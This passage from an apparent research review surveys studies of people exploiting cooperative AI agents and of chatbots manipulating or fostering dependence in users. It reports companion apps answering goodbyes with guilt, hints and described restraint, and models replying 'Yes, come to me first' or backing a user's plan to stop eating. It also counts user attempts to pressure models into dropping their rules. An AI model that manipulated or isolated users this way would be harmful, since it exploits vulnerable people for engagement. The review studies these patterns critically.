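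| Player defects | Player 100, partner 0 | 30 points each |

Defecting earns a player 30 extra points whatever the partner does. A player may defect just because she distrusts her partner, so the choice alone doesn't show exploitation. But if she expects her partner to cooperate, she is taking an extra 60 cents for herself and costing her partner $1.40. Karpus and colleagues therefore also asked players to predict their partner's choice.

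The researchers told some participants they were playing an anonymous person and others an AI agent, whose choices imitated those of human players. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49 per cent cooperated with a person and 36 per cent with the AI. Participants expected people and the AI to cooperate about equally often. Among those who expected cooperation, 71 per cent cooperated with a person and 54 per cent with the AI.

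That last comparison includes only 111 people, and its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.06, so this result alone would be weak evidence.

The same researchers got a much clearer result from a trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to a partner, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. The partner already knows the first player has cooperated, so distrust can't explain a selfish choice. In the partner's role, 75 per cent of participants chose the equal split when a human had handed them the decision, but only 34 per cent did when an AI had.

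Karpus and colleagues used a game called Stag Hunt to test whether people simply enjoy beating a machine. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner ends up ahead of the partner but earns less than by cooperating. Participants cooperated with people 86 per cent of the time and with the AI 80 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that they defected in the other games for the money.

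Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which the partner first did the participant a favour that brought the partner no advantage. The participant could then split $2 equally with the partner or keep it all. When the partner was human, 43 per cent of participants split the money, compared with 22 per cent when the partner was an AI. Participants who kept it all reported feeling less guilty when their partner was an AI.

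*People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had already reported a lack of guilt in bargaining games against computers. This would help explain the exploitation, since people who expect to feel bad about a selfish choice have a reason to avoid it. But Karpus and colleagues asked participants about their feelings after the game, and some may have taken the AI's money first and decided afterwards that an AI doesn't matter.

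### Two motives for the same choice

*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) used the same payoffs with 402 people in the United Kingdom. Each person played ten rounds, every time with a new partner labelled as a human or a bot. In eight of the rounds, the label also gave the partner's gender. A computer simulated all the partners and chose their moves at random.

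Participants cooperated with supposed humans in 52 per cent of rounds and with bots in 49 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their predictions of what their partner would do show a difference in motive that the choices alone do not. When participants defected, they expected their partner to cooperate in 29.5 per cent of cases against a supposed human and 40.6 per cent against a bot. Multiplying these shares by the defection rates gives the approximate make-up of all decisions.

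| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 52% | 49% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 34% | 30% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 14% | 21% |

Participants exploited bots about 50% more often than they exploited humans, but they defected out of distrust slightly less often with bots, so they cooperated with both at nearly the same rate.

Participants may have cooperated more with the bots than people did in earlier studies because these bots were given a gender, as Bazazi and colleagues suggest, but the earlier studies also recruited different people and introduced the AI differently. The gender labels did affect how participants treated their partners. Exploitation made up 49 per cent of defections against partners labelled female and 18 per cent of those against partners labelled male, and it was most common against female bots. A company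 that gives its assistant a woman's name and voice to make it more likeable may also make it more likely to be exploited.

### Who pays when a machine loses

An exploitative pattern has to make the other party lose something, and a machine has no use for money. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* reviews more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and finds that they differed drastically in what happened to the machine's winnings and what participants knew about it. In some studies a real person collected the money, while in others participants heard nothing about who would get it or learned that nobody would.

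*Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares several arrangements for who, if anyone, gets the machine's money. It reports that in an experiment with 1,198 people, the choice of arrangement made a big difference to how people treated the machine. If nobody gets the money, a selfish choice takes nothing from anyone and may be sensible.

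Karpus and colleagues partly dealt with this problem in later experiments by telling half the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. People were still keen to exploit it in the trust game. But an institution is a more remote victim than a particular person, and Karpus and colleagues call for experiments in which the AI's losses clearly matter to somebody. Chatbot users may likewise give little thought to whoever their behaviour harms.

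*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that the exploitation of cooperative AI agents is not common to all cultures. This finding is hard to explain only by the properties of machines, such as their inability to be hurt, because those properties are the same everywhere.

These games last one round, whereas a chatbot user can come back every day. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers varied whether the partner was a bot and whether participants believed it was one. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing with bots. A strategy that works over many rounds may therefore fail if people know a machine is using it.

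*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists how short experiments relate to long-term behaviour as one of the field's open questions. It also describes mathematical models in which a few agents that always cooperate are enough to sustain cooperation across a whole population. A machine that lets individuals exploit it could therefore still do some good overall, though these models are far simpler than any real group of chatbot users.

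### Paying to train a fairer AI

People do not always put their own earnings first when they deal with AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so someone who turns down $2 because the split is unfair gives up $2 to punish the proposer. Participants received offers from people or an AI. The researchers told some of them that their answers would train an AI to make proposals.

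Across five experiments, people who believed they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them the training was over. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and payouts ranged from $1 to $6, according to WashU Arts & Sciences, part of the researchers' university.

It is less clear why they did it. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* states that participants wanted to teach the AI what is fair. But the researchers hadn't asked about motives, and in WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggested that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Participants kept rejecting such offers when no AI was learning from them, which habit explains at least as well as a wish to teach.

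This result limits what we can conclude from the other games but doesn't contradict them. Treiman and colleagues' participants were defending their own share, and no AI had treated them generously in a way they could exploit. Researchers could connect the two findings by telling players in a prisoner's dilemma that the AI will learn from their defections. If people then exploited it less, an assistant could discourage exploitation by telling users, truthfully, that their conduct shapes later versions. Karpus and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that machines that learn from selfish players will cooperate less with everyone.

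### Abuse of early chatbots

Researchers labelled abuse of conversational systems before ChatGPT existed. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) collected messages to three systems. Alana v2 was a voice assistant built for an Amazon competition, and CarbonBot was a Facebook Messenger chatbot meant to persuade people to buy carbon offsets for their flights. The third was a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions.

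Eight gender studies students rated the messages on a scale from +1 (not abusive) to −3 (overt incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination). They could see the preceding turns, since context can change the meaning of a remark, and also recorded the type of abuse, its target, and whether it was explicit. At least three students rated each of the 6,837 messages, giving 20,710 ratings in total. Cercas Curry and colleagues kept every rating instead of only the majority label for each message, because people differ in what they find abusive.

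The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message was abusive (0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several annotators). They agreed less on how severe the abuse was (0.46) and very little on whether it was explicit or implicit (0.26). A question such as "are you stupid" could be an insult or a sincere question about what a program can do.

At least one annotator found abuse in 27 per cent of the messages, but this is not an estimate of how common abuse was, because the researchers chose many of the Alana and ELIZA messages from conversations that contained offensive words. They labelled all of CarbonBot's much smaller collection, and 6.7 per cent of those ratings were abusive. That figure is closer to a base rate, though only for people talking to a bot trying to sell them something.

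In ConvAbuse, 92 per cent of the abuse was aimed at the system itself. By comparison, fewer than half of the abusive messages in one Twitter dataset were aimed at the person addressed. Sexual harassment was the most common type, at about 40 per cent, and Alana, which had a female name and voice, received more of it than the other systems. ConvAbuse shows that people mistreat conversational systems in ways that models trained on social media might miss. But the labels do not record whether users gained anything from the abuse, and most of these users had little to gain by insulting a program that could only chat.

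### Three kinds of mistreatment, two detectors

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) audited a much larger set of conversations with language models. They covered all 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from April to August 2023. These conversations contained 1,498,473 user turns and involved 25 models. Most people in the collection were trying out models on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing them, or on a related demonstration page.

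Zeng and colleagues distinguish three things that people often lump together:

- hostility, such as insulting or threatening the model
- coercion, which means putting pressure on the model to drop its rules
- solicitation, which means asking for sexual, violent or hateful text

Coercion comes closest to exploitation as defined here, because the user tries to get something by abusing the model's readiness to comply. Hostility often gains the user nothing. Someone who asks for a violent story may be treating the model no worse than someone who asks for a recipe, although a third party may suffer if someone uses the story to harass them.

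The researchers compared two detectors. The first was their own lexicon of 92 text patterns in eight categories, meant to catch speech aimed at the model. The second was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which rates whether text is toxic. The dataset included the classifier's labels, and the main comparison used only those for harassment and hate.

The lexicon flagged 31,755 turns and the moderation classifier 16,484, but both flagged only 3,240 of the same turns. The detectors agreed on about 97 per cent of turns because neither flagged most of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12. An attempt to override a model's rules may contain no offensive word, so the moderation classifier doesn't flag it. A request for a racist joke is toxic but isn't an attack on the model, so the lexicon usually doesn't flag it. A company that measured abuse of its assistant with a moderation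 classifier alone would miss most of the coercion and count much solicitation as abuse.

### From 3 per cent to 0.9

The audit's largest figure is the 4.96 per cent of user turns that triggered at least one detector. This figure covers every moderation label, and sexual content was the most common. It mainly reflects what people asked the models to write.

A narrower count includes only the 44,999 user turns (3.00 per cent) flagged by the lexicon or by the moderation labels for harassment and hate. To estimate how many were correctly flagged, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 check samples against a written rubric that excluded quotations, fiction, translation exercises and hostility towards third parties. Precision differed between the groups. Multiplying the number of turns in each group by that group's precision gives a corrected count.

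| Turns flagged by | Number | Precision | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both detectors | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Moderation labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

Dividing 13,470 by 1,498,473 gives 0.90 per cent. Zeng and colleagues put the 95 per cent confidence interval at 0.82 to 0.99. More than two-thirds of the narrower count was therefore false alarms.

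Even the corrected figure includes more than hostility. The lexicon's precision was 82 per cent for attempts to override a model's rules and 73 per cent for pressure to produce sexual content, but 30 per cent for insults and under 12 per cent for profanity. If each category's share of turns is multiplied by its precision, insults, threats and profanity aimed at the model make up only about 0.13 per cent of turns, and attempts to override the rules about 0.35 per cent. Zeng and colleagues describe coercion and solicitation as about half of the lexicon's real cases, but their figures for the separate categories imply about 85 per cent.

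The count of coercion is also a better measure of messages than of people. The lexicon flagged 6,403 turns as attempts to override a model's rules, but these contained only 2,199 distinct texts, because users copied prompts from one another. The audit counts attempts whether or not they succeeded, and some users of the site, which is for comparing models, were presumably testing the models out of curiosity.

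The corrected figure still leaves out cases that both detectors missed. One of the researchers read 29 turns that neither had flagged and found mistreatment in four (13.8 per cent). If that rate held for all unflagged turns, about 13 per cent of user turns would contain missed mistreatment. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval (5.5 per cent), missed cases would make up about 5 per cent of user turns, several times the corrected figure. The 29 turns came from one small part of the dataset, so they can't support an estimate for the whole. All four missed cases involved solicitation or pressure in role-play, and none was an insult, so the corrected rate may be much too low for mistreatment in general but roughly right for hostility.

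The precision figures are also uncertain. Claude saw each message without the rest of the conversation, and the stored text for 13 per cent of the lexicon sample had been cut off before the words that triggered the flag. A human checked 107 of Claude's verdicts and mostly agreed, but none of those verdicts concerned coercion or sexual content, which make up most of the corrected count.

### Some models attract hostile users

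The moderation labels for harassment and hate appeared in 0.54 per cent of conversations with Anthropic's Claude 1 and 7.21 per cent of those with FastChat-T5, a small open model. FastChat-T5 may have provoked its users, for example by giving bad answers. Zeng and colleagues tested this by separating each user's first message, which the user writes before seeing any reply, from later messages.

The share of first messages that were flagged ranged from 0.20 to 7.03 per cent across models, a 36-fold difference. For later messages, the share ranged from 0.34 to 2.26 per cent, less than a sevenfold difference. Much of the variation in first messages came from people pasting the same opening prompt, but the gap was still about 15-fold after the researchers removed duplicates. They conclude that models differ mainly in whom they attract, because people who want abusive or explicit text seek out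 models with a reputation for providing it.

The split between opening and later messages is rough. Later messages also partly reflect whom a model attracts, because someone who arrives in a hostile mood may stay hostile. The dataset also doesn't show which users chose their model and which were given an unnamed one for a blind comparison, and the second group couldn't have sought out a particular model. Still, a company that finds more abuse of its new model should check the opening messages before concluding that the model's behavior is the cause.

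Timing helps to distinguish planned coercion from frustration. The lexicon flagged 1.14 per cent of opening messages as coercive but only 0.53 per cent of second messages, as we would expect if people arrive with a prepared prompt. Among conversations with at least twelve user turns, flags for hostility rose from 0.53 per cent at the second turn to 1.25 per cent at the twelfth. Growing irritation could explain this rise, but most of the hostility flags were for profanity, which the lexicon usually got wrong, and long conversations may contain more fiction with swearing in it.

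### Apologies and hostility

Zeng and colleagues also found that the lexicon flagged 3.16 per cent of users' messages immediately after the model apologised, compared with 1.66 per cent after other replies. After adjusting for features such as refusals and the length of the previous reply, the odds of a flag after an apology were 1.56 times as high based on the lexicon and 2.19 times as high based on the moderation labels.

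Across 24 models, however, those that apologised more received less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47). Both findings can be true, as an invented example shows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that contain an apology | 20% | 5% |
| Hostile messages after an apology | 2% | 6% |
| Hostile messages after other replies | 1% | 3% |
| Hostile messages overall | 1.2% | 3.2% |

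Within each model, hostility is twice as common after an apology, but Model A apologises four times as often as the other model and gets less than half as much hostility overall. This could happen if more carefully trained models both apologise more and attract calmer people. Comparing only the models' averages could therefore make it seem that apologies soothe users.

Apologies do not necessarily cause the hostility. Models often apologise because a user has just complained, and that user is more likely to be rude in the next message too. Adjusting for whether the user's previous message was flagged reduced the odds ratio from 1.56 to 1.25 with the lexicon and from 2.19 to 1.64 with the moderation labels. This adjustment can't account for irritation that neither detector flagged.

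The researchers suggest that empty apologies annoy people. In a sample of genuine apologies, 57 per cent came with a refusal or a non-answer. The association remained when the researchers excluded replies that matched their refusal patterns, and when they excluded conversations with attempts to override the rules. A developer could test the explanation by randomly removing the apology from some replies without changing anything else.

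The finding is only indirect evidence about exploitation, because users who become angry when a model fails them are not gaining by abusing its goodwill. A more relevant study would test whether users who get their way after insulting or pressuring a model do it again.

### Current systems and returning users

Zeng and colleagues warn that their rates describe behaviour on a site for evaluating models, not ordinary use. The models are also more than three years old. Newer models may resist pressure better, and some can end an abusive conversation, so the opportunities for exploitation have changed and users may gain less from it.

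Studies of ordinary conversations may remove the relevant material before analysis, as Sharma and colleagues' first filter did. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection after excluding those tagged as adversarial or explicit. That exclusion is reasonable for studying how models fail people who want help, but it means the sample can't be used to measure how often users try to take advantage of a model.

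The LMSYS dataset has no user identifiers, so the 6,403 flagged attempts to override a model's rules could have come from thousands of people or from a few persistent ones. Finding out which would require records that link each user's conversations.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) follows users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through account logins and cookies, and compares those active on only a few days with those active on more than 25. Because the Copilot data are private, the study repeats its analysis on a newer version of WildChat, where users can be identified only by scrambled IP addresses and approximate location. It treats its results for individual WildChat users with caution, because a whole office may share an address and one person may use several. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) also uses WildChat to study how people's use of chatbots develops.

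Researchers could apply a codebook for coercion to linked records like these and check what users do after an attempt succeeds. If users who succeeded tried again the following week more often than users who failed, that would be evidence of habitual exploitation. It would not prove that success caused the repetition, because people who are good at getting round a model's rules may also be the most determined to try. When developers fix a weakness in a model, they could get closer to an answer by comparing users who had relied on that weakness with similar users who had not.

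## Tests with simulated users

People choose their own chatbots, so differences between two systems' chat logs may come from differences between their users. Simulated users avoid this problem. They are language models instructed to play a person, such as a lonely widower, in conversation with the system under test. Researchers can test eight chatbots with the same widower, repeat the test with a control version that isn't instructed to grow attached, and rewind a conversation to see how it goes after a different reply. They can also test how chatbots answer someone who is suicidal or delusional without putting anyone in danger. But a simulated user can't lose sleep or neglect friends, so these tests measure only how a chatbot behaves. Showing whether that behavior affects people requires studies of real users.

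### Goodbyes to six companion apps

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11 and 23 per cent of real conversations with three chatbots contained a farewell, and the share passed 50 per cent among very long conversations. A company that earns more when people stay longer therefore often gets a clear signal that someone is about to leave.

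The researchers then tested six companion apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote four casual messages, each following on from the app's previous reply. The researchers followed these with a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list and recorded the app's answer. They did this 200 times per app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that the app could not draw on earlier conversations. No departing user wrote these 1,200 goodbyes, although the paper's abstract describes them as "real farewells".

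Two of the authors read the answers and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that the chatbot will suffer if the user goes
- pressing the user with questions
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- restraining the user in words, for example by describing a grab at their arm

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
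|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4 per cent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31.2 per cent. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative answers, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they knew the hypothesis, and the analysis included only the answers on which they agreed. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that commercial incentives produce the manipulation, but one such app is weak evidence. On Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, which users create, so a clingy goodbye may come from a character's creator rather than the company. De Freitas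 and colleagues leave open whether the companies intended the manipulation.

### Staying after the goodbye

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4-based companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages modelled on the apps' answers. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They did not know they would be paid for the extra time, so money gave them no reason to stay.

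| Answer to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Words of physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Suggestion that it is too soon to leave | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative messages kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The hint drew more than 15 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye, but the ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone replied to the neutral goodbye. The hint extended conversations by less than a minute and a half.

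Many of the people who kept writing were still trying to leave, even though measuring engagement by number of messages would include their replies. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, and in 75 per cent of them the participant repeated that they were going. About 43 per cent of the participants were polite, and one who had just received the message about physical restraint offered to talk again that evening.

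A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the hint. The hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so the chatbot did not need to build a relationship first. It made people more curious than the neutral goodbye did, but it did not increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing.

In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges, set in an invented app, and rated how likely they would be to quit on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the words of restraint and 70 after the claim to need the user. After the hint it was 43, not detectably higher than after the neutral goodbye, though people rated the hint as more manipulative. Because the hint was also the tactic that held people longest, it would be attractive to a company that tests its messages by their effect on usage.

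These experiments resemble the case of the woman whose companion keeps her up at night. Participants stayed longer out of curiosity and politeness. But they said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, not because they needed to sleep or eat dinner, and losing a minute once does almost no harm. The experiments do not show whether someone who hears the same hint every evening stays each time, learns to ignore it or deletes the app.

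### Escalating attachment

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond as a user becomes more attached over a whole conversation, whereas the farewell study tested a single reply at the end of a short chat. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users: a computer science student, a married woman who writes fiction, a lawyer with a difficult friendship, and a widowed retiree. Each began with an ordinary request, such as the student's request for help before a midterm exam.

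The simulated user could then escalate by treating the chatbot as a conscious person, expressing affection for it, or handing it more and more decisions. The instructions for affection began with thanks that went beyond the chatbot's usefulness, moved on to asking whether the two were friends, and ended with something close to a declaration of love. The five conditions were each kind of escalation alone, all three together, and a control in which the user avoided all of them. The researchers ran every combination of four people, five conditions and eight models five times, which produced 800 conversations of up to 12 turns.

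Two language models, acting as judges, scored each reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals, such as whether the model returned affectionate language or presented itself as a substitute for human company. A reply that kept a boundary scored 0, a neutral one 1, a mildly reinforcing one 2 and an actively reinforcing one 3. When a user wanted to rely on a Grok model for decisions, it answered, "Yes, come to me first", and both judges gave the reply a 3.

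According to the main judge, six of the eight models reinforced attachment significantly more when the user escalated in all three ways than in the control. Their average scores rose by 0.24 (OpenAI's GPT-5.3 chat model) to 0.85 (Google's Gemini 3 Flash). The two exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The simulated user could end a conversation early if the chatbot had firmly refused or had conceded everything. Each model had 80 escalating conversations; 71 of Claude Haiku's ended in refusal, and 74 of Gemini 3 Flash's ended in full concession.

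Models from the same company behaved more alike than models of similar size from different companies. Singh and colleagues conclude that a company's training choices matter more than a model's size. This is plausible, but they tested only two models from each of four companies. If they are right, a company could reduce the behaviour without building a weaker model.

### How two judges can agree and disagree

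The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that played the user. The second was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. To compare them, Singh and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether two judges put conversations in the same order:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. This form of the equation applies when there are no ties. A ρ of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relation. The two judges' overall scores had a ρ of 0.80, which researchers would often accept as evidence that an LLM judge is reliable. An invented example shows why that can mislead.

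| Average score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model, control | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Cautious model, escalation | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Warm model, control | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Warm model, escalation | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The judges rank the four rows in the same order except for the first two, which are reversed, so the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. Escalation changes both judges' scores for the warm model. For the cautious model, however, escalation raises Judge A's reinforcement score by 0.3 and lowers Judge B's by 0.1. The correlation is high because both judges' scores separate the warm model from the cautious one, which was not in dispute.

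The choice of judge also affected the results in CoMPASS. The study had 24 planned comparisons, which tested each of its eight models on each of three kinds of escalation separately. With Claude as the judge, 22 of them showed a significant increase, but with GPT-5.2 only 12 did. The two judges' verdicts differed on 10 comparisons, and in 7 of those even the direction of the effect differed. When all three kinds of escalation were combined, four models showed a significant increase under GPT-5.2 rather than six. Each comparison was made within a single model, and at that level the average rank correlation between the judges was only 0.47.

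As a judge, Claude gave 52 per cent of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave 9 per cent a 0 and usually gave a 1 instead. This raised GPT-5.2's scores in the control and left less room for them to increase. Singh and colleagues suspect that the difference came from an instruction in the scoring rubric to give ordinary empathy towards a distressed user a 1 on the signals for dependency. GPT-5.2 may have applied this instruction to all seven signals.

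No human scored the conversations, so there is no way to tell which judge was right. The judges ranked the eight models in almost the same order (ρ = 0.98), which makes the ranking fairly reliable. The size of the gap between models is not reliable, because the most reinforcing model scored 7.1 times as high as the least reinforcing one when Claude was the judge, but only 2.4 times as high when GPT-5.2 was.

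### Four courses a conversation can take

Some chatbot behaviour is harmless to most people but reinforces a particular illness. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks whether a door handle is contaminated may feel better when a chatbot says it is clean, and therefore ask again an hour later. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) audited chatbots for such cycles. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan or seeking closeness with the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. LLM judges rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was from 1 to 10.

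Risk tended to build up over several turns. To describe how, the researchers treated each conversation as a list of ten scores and had an algorithm group similar lists. They settled on four groups:

- low risk throughout
- gradual escalation
- early escalation
- recovery after early concerning replies

A test of single replies would miss the difference between the last two groups, because both start badly. The researchers chose four groups because that number gave the highest silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are well separated. But the score was only 0.32, compared with 0.31 for three groups, so the four groups are better understood as a convenient summary than as distinct types.

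In the same audit, Weilnhammer and colleagues also reran conversations with one message changed, which would be impossible with real people. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each of about 500 conversations with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in an unchanged copy of the same conversation. This effect was modest, but it did not detectably fade over those turns. When the researchers instead replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one, the chatbot's reply also became safer, so both sides contributed to the escalation.

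Unlike Singh and colleagues, these researchers checked their judges against human experts. They had 27 doctors rate 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. The doctors found the simulated users fairly realistic, rating them 4.15 out of 5 on average. Their ratings of the chatbots' behaviour had a correlation of 0.49 with the LLM judge's, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The judge therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, though the doctors often disagreed. Probably few of them specialised in mental health, since none of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist.

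### Vulnerable personas on Replika

CoMPASS and the clinical audit tested models through programming interfaces, without the instructions, memory and filters that a finished product may add. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested a finished product, Replika, using paid accounts set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. They wrote nine personas with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, an eating disorder or an incel identity (men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships), and a clinical psychologist reviewed the personas. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played them. A second instance of the model checked each message before it went to Replika and had it rewritten if it did not suit the persona.

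Each persona first spent 40 exchanges getting to know Replika and then went through scenarios such as hiding an eating disorder or planning violence. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, GPT-5 labelled 90.9 per cent as supportive or mirroring, 3.3 per cent as redirecting the conversation, and 1.4 per cent as refusing or setting a boundary. The 90.9 per cent figure is hard to interpret by itself, because the label covers ordinary sympathy and about a fifth of the exchanges came from the harmless opening phase.

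GPT-5 labelled 15.2 per cent of the replies as harmful. Supportive replies were most often harmful when a persona announced a risky plan (71.8 per cent). When one persona said she wanted to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to support her "no matter what". In the scenario about withdrawal from other people, 46.9 per cent of replies were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." That reply comes closest to exploitation, because a company that sells companionship gains when a customer has no other source of it. When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.ai, 35.7 per cent of the replies were harmful.

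GPT-5's harm labels matched human ones on 86.8 per cent of 250 exchanges. But if about 15 per cent of those exchanges were harmful, as in the full set, labelling every reply harmless would have matched on about 85 per cent. The study also had no persona without a vulnerability, so it cannot show whether Replika treats vulnerable people differently from anyone else.

### Persistence, length and prevalence

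A simulated user may write convincing messages and still behave unlike a real person over a whole conversation. CoMPASS instructed its simulated user to keep escalating when the chatbot suggested talking to friends or a professional, and never to have a moment of insight. Some real users would take the suggestion. A chatbot whose gentle advice works on most people could therefore score poorly, while one that refuses coldly and drives lonely people to a worse app could score well.

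The tests also use a 12-turn conversation to represent months of use. Singh and colleagues think this makes their results understate the problem. In one preliminary run of 36 turns, Grok 3 Fast called the user "my beloved" and supported their choice to live entirely for the chatbot. But that was a single run, and compressing a year's attachment into 12 messages could also exaggerate the problem, if abrupt declarations of love get replies that a slower relationship would not.

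Using one model in several roles can introduce shared errors. In CoMPASS, Claude Sonnet 4 was both the simulated user and the main judge, so the same assumptions about what counts as escalation may have shaped both the messages and the scores. The two Claude models under test also received the best scores. GPT-5.2 ranked the models in nearly the same order, so bias in the judge is an unlikely explanation. However, the simulated user was always a Claude model, and a different model might have exposed weaknesses that Claude's messages did not.

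Weilnhammer and colleagues tested for favouritism by having four of the audited models judge the same conversations. On average, a model rated its own replies about 0.9 points less concerning than the other three did. They state that none of their main analyses used a model to judge itself. This is true of the scores for whole conversations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the nine chatbots, produced the turn-by-turn scores behind the four trajectories. In 90 of the 810 conversations, that model was the user, the chatbot and the judge of each turn.

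None of the percentages estimates how often these things happen to real users. Researchers choose the scenarios because they are dangerous and then give each one similar weight. The rate in actual use depends on how common each situation is:

overall rate = sum over all situations of (share of conversations × rate of harmful replies)

A chatbot's overall rate of harmful replies can hide frequent failures in a rare situation. If a chatbot replied harmfully in 30 per cent of conversations with people who want to stop eating, and such conversations were one in 2,000, they would add only 0.015 percentage points to the overall rate. Simulations can estimate the rate of harmful replies in a given situation, and random samples of real conversations, such as the one from Claude, can estimate how common the situation is. A company that has both could combine them.

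All four studies simulate people whom a chatbot might harm. The method would work equally well for studying people who exploit chatbots. A researcher could script a user who invents an emergency to get a forbidden answer and returns with a similar story after each success, to see whether a chatbot with memory gives in sooner. The simulated user's persistence would again be an assumption, and the test would not show how many real people behave this way.

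Researchers could check such assumptions against donated chats. They could give a language model the first half of a real conversation, have it continue as the user, and compare how often the simulated and real users escalate, change the subject or say goodbye.

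## How well classifiers detect the patterns

Researchers can spend months labelling a few hundred transcripts, but a company that wants to help users before their dependence on a chatbot gets worse needs software that applies the same labels to millions of conversations soon after they happen. Developers make several choices about how this software processes conversations and decides which to flag, and each choice affects how many of the flags are correct.

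### From a message to a flagged user

A developer first decides how much text the classifier receives (the input window). "I can't sleep" means little by itself, but may be a sign of dependence if the user has just asked the chatbot to stay with her all night. Later messages can also clarify an earlier one, but a classifier that has to warn immediately can't use them.

The developer then needs a model to classify the window. One option is to prompt a general language model with the codebook's definition, with or without worked examples. Another is to train a model on messages that people have labelled, which takes many more labels.

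The model often produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If the score is the true probability p that the pattern is present, and a flag prevents the harm of a real case, flagging does less harm on average than ignoring the message when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

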